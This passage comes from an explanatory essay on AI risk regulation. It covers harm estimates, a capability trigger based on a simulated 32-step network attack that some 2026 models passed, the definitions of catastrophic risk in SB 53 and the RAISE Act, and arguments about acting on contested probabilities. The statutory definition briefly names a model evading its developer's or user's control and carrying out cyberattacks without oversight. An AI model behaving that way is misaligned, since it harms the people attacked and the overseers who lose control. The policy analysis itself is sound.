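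The conclusion that expected harm is far above the reference figure is fairly robust, because about $18 billion would remain even if defenders completely cancelled out the extra common crime. But this doesn't show that public release would be wrong, because the calculation leaves out what the public would lose if a company restricted access. The regulator needs to know that loss to find a break-even point. Anterola and colleagues do not present their result as a rule for release decisions.

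The proposed trigger for extra safeguards applies once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate clearly above zero. It doesn't depend on the dollar figures. None of the listed models released before April 2026 had met this condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for hacking ability, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no response under it, despite being the more capable model.

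### The limits in California and New York

SB 53, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

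The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The original version set the threshold at 100 or more people. Legislators changed it to more than 50 when they brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Both laws give a number for severity but none for probability. A 10% chance of an accident with 60 deaths would surely be "material", but it is unclear whether a one in 100,000 chance would. The limits define which outcomes companies must consider but do not set an acceptable level of risk. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

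| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

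Companies can incur these penalties by breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. Anterola and colleagues note that California has no limit shared across companies, so it has no penalty for exceeding one.

Requiring a single incident also excludes much of the harm in a polycrisis. Two linked failures that each cause $600 million in damage might count as separate incidents and fall below the limit, although together they cost $1.2 billion. Thousands of small frauds would not count either. An assessor who looked only for catastrophic risks as these laws define them would miss both.

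More rules may follow. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam also reports that members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, though none of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

### May governments act on contested probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to government limits that rest on disputed estimates, on the grounds that governments may not restrict people because of controversial beliefs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a policymaker who acts on a forecast owes people an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. They do not object when companies use forecasts for their own decisions.

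That last point is open to challenge, because a company's decision can endanger people who had no part in it. Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, usually without saying so. A company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, since much of the harm would fall on outsiders. This is a good argument about who should decide, but a regulator's guess may be no better than a company's, and the argument doesn't provide the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

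Break-even analysis supplies part of that explanation. To justify the testing requirement, the government only has to convince people that the risk is above 1%, not that it is 10%. It can publish the threat model so that a company that objects can say which step it disputes and how much that step would have to change to bring the risk below 1%. If every reasonable reading of the evidence gives a risk above 1%, disagreement about the exact figure isn't grounds to reject the policy.

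This doesn't work when reasonable estimates fall on both sides, as 0.1% and 10% do. Defenders of regulation can reply that democracies often settle disputes about facts by voting, and that citizens who lose a vote on nuclear safety or monetary policy still have to obey the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those decisions rely on tested models or long records. The argument from voting is most persuasive when the losing side can reopen the question, so it supports temporary or easily repealed rules better than permanent bans.

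Governments can also look for measures that both sides have reason to accept. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.1 units and removes a fifth of the risk by exposing problems early. It breaks even if the risk is 0.05%, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% should both support it. A ban that cost 50 units and removed the whole risk would break even at 5%, so the government would have to defend the 10% estimate to people who reasonably doubt it.
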